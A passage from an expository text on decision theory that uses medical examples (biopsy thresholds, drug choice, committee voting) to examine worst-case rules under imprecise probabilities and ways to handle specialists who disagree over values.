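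One objection is that the rule uses only the extreme reports. Suppose four specialists say 15% and one says 60%. The highest expected loss is now 1.20 for waiting and 0.85 for a biopsy, so the rule recommends a biopsy, as it would even if a hundred specialists said 15%. A defender can reply that the lone specialist may have noticed something the others missed. But if the doctor thinks this is unlikely, she has an opinion about how to weight the specialists after all and should use it.

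The rule can also make free information harmful. Suppose a patient's infection is equally likely to be strain X or strain Y. A narrow drug works only against X, and giving it to someone with Y causes a loss of 100. A broad drug works against both, but its side effects cause a loss of 60. The doctor chooses the narrow drug, which has an expected loss of 50.

A laboratory now offers to tell her whether this patient has the same strain as another, unrelated patient. Experts put the chance that the other patient has X anywhere from 10% to 90%. Whether the laboratory answers "same" or "different", the chance that her own patient has X will then also range from 10% to 90%. The highest expected loss from the narrow drug is now 90, so she switches to the broad one, with a loss of 60. She would have done better not to ask, and could predict this before asking. She could avoid this by committing to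 the narrow drug beforehand, but then she would have to go against the rule once the answer arrived.

A more permissive rule, associated with the philosopher Isaac Levi, allows any act that is best for at least one probability in the range. It doesn't require the doctor to switch drugs, but it often leaves her with several permitted acts and no way to choose between them. Choosing by the worst case is easiest to defend when she has no basis for weighting the reports and values a guaranteed minimum more than a good average result.

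### When the evaluators want different things

Suppose the doctor knows every specialist's reliability exactly, and their combined evidence gives a 20% chance of cancer. The specialist who recommends a biopsy above a 10% chance still disagrees with the one whose threshold is one in three, because they differ over how bad a missed cancer is. Knowing their reliability helps the doctor estimate the chance of cancer, but past scans can't show how much a patient should fear a missed cancer or an unnecessary biopsy.

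Methods that infer reliability from agreement can mislead here. If three specialists use the lower threshold and two use the higher one, the three will agree with one another on every spot between 10% and 33%. An algorithm such as Dawid-Skene will then rate the other two as less accurate, although they have made no mistakes, and will make the majority's values look like facts.

Unanimous recommendations can also hide a conflict of values, and separating the evidence from the values may change the decision. Suppose one specialist gives a 40% chance of cancer and has a threshold for a biopsy of 33%, while another gives 12% and has a threshold of 10%. Both recommend a biopsy. But if the doctor averages their probabilities, she gets 26%, and a patient who shares the first specialist's values should wait.

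**Reporting the split.** One option is to report the disagreement without resolving it. For example, a doctor can tell a patient that the chance of cancer is about 20%, that three specialists would order a biopsy and two would wait, and that they differ over how bad a missed cancer would be. The doctor should keep the probability and the vote separate, or the patient may take "three out of five recommend a biopsy" to mean a 60% chance of cancer. Reporting the split works well when the listener has the right to decide. It is less useful to a committee that has to act, because the members who disagree must still reach a decision.

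**Serving groups separately.** Suppose half of patients with such spots think a missed cancer is nine times as bad as a needless biopsy, and the other half think it is twice as bad. We can count a needless biopsy as a loss of 1 for everyone.

| Policy at a 20% chance of cancer | Loss for the first group | Loss for the second group | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biopsy for everyone | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
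| Wait for everyone | 1.8 | 0.4 | 1.1 |
| Let each patient choose | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.6 |

Treating the two groups separately is better for one and no worse for the other than any common policy. But it is impossible when one decision binds everybody, as a court's verdict does. It can also be unfair if one group's choice uses up appointments that the other group needs.

**Using a fair procedure.** If the hospital needs a single threshold, its staff can agree on how to choose one before they know the result. Suppose five members of a committee want thresholds of 5%, 10%, 20%, 33% and 50%, and they have agreed to use the median, which is 20%. As long as each member prefers results closer to her own figure, nobody gains by exaggerating. The result has authority because the members agreed to the method and it treats them equally, even though 20% is no more correct than the other figures.

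Giving everyone an equal vote may not be fair if the same people always lose. If three partners in a medical practice want late opening hours and two want early ones, a monthly majority vote always gives the three their way. If the partners draw one name each month and follow that person's wish, the two get their way 40% of the time on average. Taking turns gives the same shares without relying on luck. The partners may still disagree about which procedure is fair, but they are more likely to agree if they choose one before anyone knows which months matter most.
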